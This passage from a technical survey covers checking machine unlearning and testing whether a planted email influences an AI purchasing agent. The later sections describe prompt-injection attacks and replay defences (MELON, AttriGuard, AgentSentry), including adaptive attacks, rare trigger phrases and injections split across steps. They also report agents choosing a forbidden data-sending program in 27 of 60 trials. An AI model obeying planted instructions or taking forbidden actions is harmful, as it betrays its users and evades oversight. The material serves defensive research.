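Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all for yes-or-no classification tasks. They report that proving the unlearning adds little computation to proving the training. The main obstacle is therefore the computation needed to prove the training, and the models tested are far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the data beyond the claim itself, and adds defences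 against two forging attacks. In one, the company manipulates the random choice of batches, and in the other it replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbour of the same class.

Trusted hardware avoids some of this overhead. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) run sharded training inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected region of a processor that can sign statements about the code it has run. A company could still unlearn the article from one copy of the model and keep serving customers with another, which no proof about a single model would catch. To prevent this, the enclave ties each prediction to the model that passed the check, and an auditor monitors later predictions.

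With this approach, users have to trust Intel and its signing keys. Weng and colleagues do not consider attacks that steal keys by observing the processor's side effects, or attacks that hijack the running program. The enclave they used offered applications about 94 megabytes of protected memory, and a newer version offered 188. A language model with a billion parameters needs about 2,000 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. The system can keep data outside the enclave and check it on the way in, but it would have to move a large model through that small memory repeatedly.

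### Certified unlearning

Some approximate methods come with a proof that the result is close to what retraining would produce. Most earlier ones suit models such as logistic regression, whose training problem is convex, meaning roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Neural networks don't have this property, and several methods also require smooth activation functions, which many networks lack. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids both requirements by fine-tuning the model on the retained data while adding random noise.

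The noise makes a proof possible. Suppose the weights of the company's model are a distance D from those of a model retrained without the article. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10D is added to every weight of both models, the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions is only about 0.04, so even someone who inspects every weight can hardly tell which model the company started from. Later training cannot increase this distance, provided it uses only the retained data and fresh randomness. The reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps and still has never seen the article.

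Adding all the noise at once would ruin a large model. In a network with a billion weights, the noise would move the weights about 316,000 times as far as the gap it is meant to hide. Spreading the noise over many steps allows training on the retained data to repair some of the damage. Researchers had already shown that, in convex problems, an example's protection improves with each noisy step that doesn't use it. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* extends this idea to non-convex training. Chourasia and Shah also base their unlearning algorithm on noisy gradient descent, and design it to protect deleted records even when people choose their deletions after seeing earlier models.

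This kind of approximation keeps a guarantee because it bounds the difference between two procedures over all their possible results. A resemblance between one unlearned model and one retrained model does not establish such a bound. To get the certificate, the company still needs the retained data, which local methods do not require, and the certificate limits the remaining influence without eliminating it.

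An outsider also has to believe that the company ran the certified procedure, so Thudi and colleagues recommend combining certificates with checks on the algorithm. Those checks would have to cover the noise, because a company that could pick its own "random" numbers could choose ones that leave the model, and the article's influence on it, almost unchanged.

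## Testing for influence by running the agent again

A replay test runs the purchasing agent again without the email and compares the results. It requires no proof or access to the inside of the model, and it takes very little computation compared with retraining a language model to find out how one article affected it. How much the test can establish depends on whether the tester can return the agent to the same starting state before each run.

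### Systems that cannot be reset

Tschantz and colleagues distinguish three ways to study a system from outside. Monitoring means only watching it. Testing means controlling it fully, including being able to restore its starting state before every run. Experimenting falls between the two, because the analyst chooses some inputs and sees some outputs but cannot reset the system. Researchers who study how Google picks advertisements are experimenting, as is a supplier who sends emails to another company's purchasing agent and watches which orders come back.

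Two theorems limit what experimenting can establish. By the first, any method that ever reports interference will report it for some system that has none. By the second, any method that ever reports noninterference will report it for some system that has interference, provided that X and the output each have at least two possible values. Both theorems hold even if the system is deterministic and the analyst sees every input. The proofs work by imagining an impostor:

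1. Suppose the supplier sends emails for a month, sees a certain series of orders, and concludes that the emails affected them. Now imagine an agent that places exactly that series of orders whatever arrives. The supplier would see the same month and draw the same conclusion, which would be false.
2. Suppose the supplier concludes instead that the emails had no effect. Now imagine an agent that places the same orders after those emails, but would have switched suppliers if one of them had been different. Again the supplier would see the same month and be wrong.

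Real systems change over time for reasons unrelated to the input being tested. Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers reload a news page 200 times, a minute apart. Each browser seemed to receive one set of ads for a while and then a different set. An analyst who changed an input just as the ads switched could have mistaken the switch for an effect of the input.

### What a reset makes possible

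Unlike the supplier, a company that runs its own agent can start every run from the same state. The model's weights stay the same between runs, and the company can give each run a fresh context and restore the agent's notes and files from a saved copy. The first impostor, an agent that plays back a fixed series of orders, can no longer mislead the test because it starts the series again after every reset, so its first order is the same whichever email it receives. If a deterministic agent acts differently in two runs that differ only in the email, this therefore proves interference.

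Testing an agent that samples its outputs takes more runs. Repeated runs from the same state, with and without the email, are draws from two fixed distributions, and a statistical test can tell the distributions apart with a known error rate.

Even if the tester resets the agent before each run, the agent may treat every tested email alike and still obey one that nobody tested. To rule this out, the tester would have to try every value of the input X with every setting of the other inputs. That may be feasible if X is a yes-or-no field on an otherwise fixed form. It is infeasible for emails, because even 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ sequences. Replay can therefore detect influence, but it can bound its size only for the inputs that someone tried.

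### The permutation test

To decide whether the email made a difference, Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which makes no assumption about how the system works inside. For the purchasing agent, it goes as follows:

1. The tester plans a number of runs and picks at random which of them will include the email.
2. Before looking at any results, the tester chooses a statistic, such as the share of orders for B with the email minus the share without it.
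3. The tester computes the statistic for the actual results.
4. The tester keeps the results, shuffles the labels "with email" and "without email" in every possible way, and computes the statistic each time.

The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the actual one. If the email has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the actual labelling should not stand out. Suppose the tester makes four runs of each kind, and the agent picks B every time with the email and A every time without it. Only one of the 70 possible labellings gives a difference that large, so p is 1/70, or about 0.014. Now suppose the tester makes ten runs of each kind, and the agent picks B seven times with the email and six times without it. Exactly half of the 184,756 possible labellings give at least that difference, so p is 0.50 and the tester has learned almost nothing. With hundreds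 of runs, a program draws a random sample of shuffles instead of going through them all.

Many common tests require that runs do not affect one another, which is hard to guarantee on a shared service. In four repetitions of one experiment, Tschantz and colleagues found that browsers running alone received more varied advertisements than browsers running beside seven others, for example 37 distinct advertisements compared with 25. A permutation test remains valid even when runs affect one another, as long as the tester assigns the email at random and otherwise treats the runs identically. Random assignment also helps if a provider updates its model halfway through, because the update is then unlikely to coincide with the split between runs with and without the email.

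The result also depends on which statistic the tester compares. If the input has opposite effects on large and small orders that cancel in the overall share, the tester has to compare each group separately to detect them.

A planted marker can make the test much more sensitive, but only to copied text. Map publishers have long added false streets to catch copiers. A tester could put an invented reference number in the email of one run out of 100. If the number appears in that run's order and in no other, p is 1/100.

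### How many runs it takes

Suppose a tester wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the email's effect on the purchasing agent, a shift from 0.60 to 0.70. By the usual approximation, the number of runs of each kind is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40))² / 0.10² ≈ 356.

The factor 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power, and 0.65 is the average of the two probabilities. An exact permutation test needs slightly more runs. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift from 0.60 to 0.65 takes about 1,470 runs of each kind, and a shift from 0.60 to 0.61 takes about 37,500.

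A different calculation applies to events that should never happen, such as a payment to a stranger. If the payment has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.01. After 300 runs without a payment, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. An agent that places 1,000 orders a day could still make up to about ten such payments a day at that rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a payment.

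Neither figure accounts for a rare trigger. If the tester repeats one email, both figures describe only that email. If the tester draws emails at random, they describe an average over emails of that kind. Suppose the agent obeys any email that contains a certain phrase, and one ordinary email in a million contains it. The chance that 300 random emails include the phrase is 0.03 percent, so the test would almost certainly find no influence. Its limit of 1 percent would be correct for ordinary mail but would not apply to an attacker who knows the phrase and puts it in every message.

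### Different answers at temperature zero

If an agent were deterministic, two runs, one with the input and one without, could replace 712. But gpt-4o-mini's answers varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make them deterministic.

One reason is that computers round to limited precision after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the numbers from 256 to 512 are spaced 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. The number of requests in a batch affects how the hardware splits up the long sums inside the model. A token's score can therefore change slightly with the number of other people using the service, and if two tokens are nearly tied, which one scores higher can change.

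*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a model's output changes when the same request is run in batches of different sizes. It compared each run with a fixed reference run and counted only the steps up to the first difference. In five open-weight models, between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens changed. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems was 0.48 percent. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a 200-token answer would have a 62 percent chance of containing at least one, after which the model would be continuing a different text.

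Strictly speaking, one user's requests then interfere with another user's answer, even if no data passes between them. Küchler and colleagues' batch checker would not detect this, because it examines the model's computation graph, and the order of additions is set at a lower level.

Chu and colleagues describe three existing remedies. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the basic operations that give the same result at every batch size. LayerCast, from 2025, does part of the arithmetic at higher precision. LLM-42, from 2026, recomputes every token in a fixed way and corrects any that differ. MarginGate does less computation because it recomputes a token only when the two leading candidates have similar scores. It recomputed 19 percent of tokens with Llama 3.1 8B and 15 percent with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, but 50 percent with a smaller model trained for reasoning. With MarginGate,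 all three models gave fully repeatable answers in the tests, and for the first two it added about half as much delay as LLM-42. The threshold for "similar" comes from sample problems, so MarginGate could still miss a change on other text.

Only the server's operator can apply these remedies, but a customer can treat the variation as one more source of noise and use a permutation test.

Replaying the agent at temperature zero can also hide influence. The purchasing agent's most likely choice is B with or without the email, since 0.70 and 0.60 are both above one half. The replay shows no difference, which is correct for an agent that always runs at temperature zero but not for one that samples.

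### Replay as a defence

Some defences against planted instructions run a replay test before the agent carries out an action. They can run only a few replays per step, but this can be enough because a successful planted instruction usually replaces the agent's action altogether instead of shifting its probability by a tenth.

MELON (Zhu et al., 2025) runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the text it read was probably enough to cause the call. For the purchasing agent, this means keeping the email and removing the manager's order.

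He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse. They keep the user's request and weaken the email:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A second model rewrites all the text that came from outside. It turns lists and code into plain sentences and turns commands into reports, so "order from B" becomes "the email tells the reader to order from B".
3. The agent receives the real request, its own real past actions and the rewritten text, and proposes its next call again.
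4. If the replay contains the same call, the program carries out the original one. If only the tool is the same, another model judges whether the differences matter. Otherwise the program blocks the call and the agent goes on with its task.

The agent acts on the original text and uses the rewritten text only for the check. When He and colleagues let the agent act on the rewritten text directly, the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack fell from 71 to 62 percent.

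*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's state each time a tool returns text, then uses up to four dry runs, in which the agent proposes an action but nothing carries it out. Two of the runs use the user's real request. The other two replace it with a probe, which asks the agent to identify any passages meant to direct it and the action they call for. The agent receives each request once with the original text and once with those passages removed. The main alarm goes off if removing the passages eliminates both the action the agent proposed and the action the probe found. Other rules look for a gradual shift over three steps, or for a suspicious action that returns later. After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned text. This method blocked every attack and completed 92 percent of attacked tasks. A version that stopped the task after an alarm also blocked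 every attack, but completed 55 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested all three defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Each cell gives the range over the three models.

| | No defence | MELON | AttriGuard | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 26–39% | 1–2% | 2–7% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks interrupted | 0% | 14–24% | 21–26% | 2–5% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 72–86% | 57–74% | 71–76% | 75–80% |
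| Attacked tasks completed | 40–58% | 28–41% | 68–75% | 72–82% |

These results come from AgentSentry's own developers and from models that are now old. In tests by He and colleagues on other models, no standard attack got past AttriGuard. They first removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because either the user had handed the decision to outside text or the attack needed no tool. This may explain part of the difference.

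The replays take time. AgentSentry raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. In attacked runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard raised the time from 11 to 32 seconds, and MELON raised it from 11 to 17.

For each model, none of 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, so the success rate is below 0.39 percent with 95 percent confidence. That limit holds only for attacks like those in the benchmark. In longer tasks, where the attacker's instruction had to persist through many steps or arrived in pieces, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Another set of attacks was designed to exploit the defence's weaknesses. Of the 19 that succeeded against an undefended agent, two also succeeded against AgentSentry.

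He et al. gave an automated attacker a description of the defence and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON had blocked every standard attack on these cases, but it failed in 82 percent of them against this attacker. AttriGuard failed in 7 percent with the same model and in 10 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase AttriGuard's 7 percent failure rate.

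### Placebo runs

A single replay can also make a chance difference look like an effect of the email. Suppose a tester runs the purchasing agent once with the email and once without it. The agent picks B and then A in 28 percent of such pairs (0.70 × 0.40). If both runs include the email, the agent still picks B and then A in 21 percent of pairs (0.70 × 0.30), so most of the apparent effect comes from random variation between runs.

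*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test how well models diagnose failed agents. A model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the action the agent originally took, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The best of 13 models scored 51 percentage points.

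Before each intervention, the program repeats every recorded action and confirms that the environment returns exactly the same data, so that a faulty reset isn't mistaken for an effect of the intervention. Canale and Soulis also dropped runs with unstable outcomes. They kept a failed run only if at most 20 percent of its placebo runs succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80 percent did, which left 103 of 143 runs.

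This screening makes large effects easy to see with only five continuations. It would not suit the purchasing agent, whose choice varies from run to run. On average, five runs with the email would give 3.5 orders for B, and five without it would give 3.

### Two worlds that differ in one hidden fact

A replay that deletes an email only from the model's context would miss any influence the email has through tools that read the inbox themselves. For example, an ordering tool might default to the supplier who emailed most recently.

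Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, found the same problem in agents that play Minecraft. The agent has to search for buried ore, but the usual mining tool looks up the ore's position in the game's data and takes the agent straight to it. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of runs with access to the hidden data, but in only 32 to 40 percent when tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched. For two models, giving the tools but not the model that access restored 70 to 98 percent of the difference in score.

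Yi and colleagues require a form of noninterference, in which each of the agent's decisions has the same distribution in any two worlds that look the same to the agent. To test for leaks, they build pairs of worlds and run the same fixed script of tool calls in both. In one kind of pair, a sealed ore lies in one of two places that the agent has never seen, and the tools must behave identically. In another kind, something changes after the agent has looked away, and the tools must act on the outdated information and fail in one of the worlds, because a tool that succeeded in both must have read the hidden fact.

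They also run the script with tools that do read the hidden data. These tools mine the sealed ore, which confirms that the test can detect a leak. A company could run a similar test by making two copies of the agent's mailbox that differ in one email and sending the same series of tool calls to each. The test doesn't run the language model, so the model's randomness can't affect the result. If the tools neither pass information from the email to the model nor use it in their own actions, any model that works only through those tools is isolated from the email. A pass covers only the cases in the script.

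### When two actions count as the same

Every replay test needs a rule for comparing actions. AgentSentry treats two proposals as equal only if they name the same tools with the same arguments, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters and extra spaces. Two orders for the same goods from the same supplier therefore count as different actions if their comments are worded differently. AttriGuard's second model can ignore such differences. Requiring exact matches instead lowered completion of harmless tasks from 71 to 65 percent and stopped no additional attacks. But a lenient model could also ignore a change that matters, such as a new account number.

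Comparing single actions can also miss a change in what led to them. In some of Zhang and colleagues' longer tests, the attack didn't change who received the final message but made the agent collect too much information for it beforehand. Seven of 48 such attacks succeeded with the rule for gradual shifts, compared with 43 without it.

Runs with identical results may still have different effects. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents were given three programs that did the same job and returned the same output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere. Agents ran the forbidden program in 27 of 60 trials when it was first on the list and never when it was lower, and the output was correct every time. Xu and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only the request, the input and the output can identify the bad run more reliably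 than by tossing a coin. If an email changes which program the purchasing agent uses to convert a price list, a replay test has to compare what the programs did as well as the lists they produced.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A tester can't place real orders 712 times. AttriGuard and AgentSentry avoid placing orders by asking the agent only for its next proposal and reusing the results of earlier tool calls. But if the agent without the email requests a different supplier's price list, no recorded result exists. To follow the counterfactual run further, the tester needs a simulation. Canale and Soulis use an invented online shop, where the program can reverse refunds and cancellations by restoring the shop's data.

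AttriGuard also keeps the agent's past actions fixed, so that small differences between the runs cannot build up. This isolates the effect of outside text on the next step, but the email may already have influenced earlier steps. Suppose the agent wrote "B is reliable" in its notes because of the email. The replay keeps that note, which may lead the agent to choose B even after the rewriting has weakened the email. The agent then makes the same choice in both runs, although it might have chosen A if it had never received the email.

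### Duplicates and tasks that need the email

A replay test can also miss an email's influence if it removes that email but leaves a duplicate. AttriGuard avoids this by weakening all outside text at once, though it can then miss two emails whose effects cancel. AgentSentry cleans only the text it selects for a given step, and its paper lists an attacker's material elsewhere in the agent's state as a remaining weakness.

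If the agent's task is to pay an invoice that arrived by email, a test that deleted the whole email would flag every correct payment. AttriGuard and AgentSentry therefore try to remove commands and leave facts. In effect, they apply a release rule that allows facts but not commands to influence the agent.

A false fact can pass such a test. Two of the 19 attacks in AgentSentry's set got through, and both presented a wrong detail as ordinary information. Every attack that beat AttriGuard was designed to make the agent visit a certain website, and a mild hint that more information was available there could be enough.

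The email recommending B may not contain a command either. If it only praises B's prices and service, the rewritten version will be much the same, and AttriGuard will probably allow the order. To detect that the email raises the probability of B from 0.60 to 0.70, the company still has to remove it completely and run the agent several hundred times.
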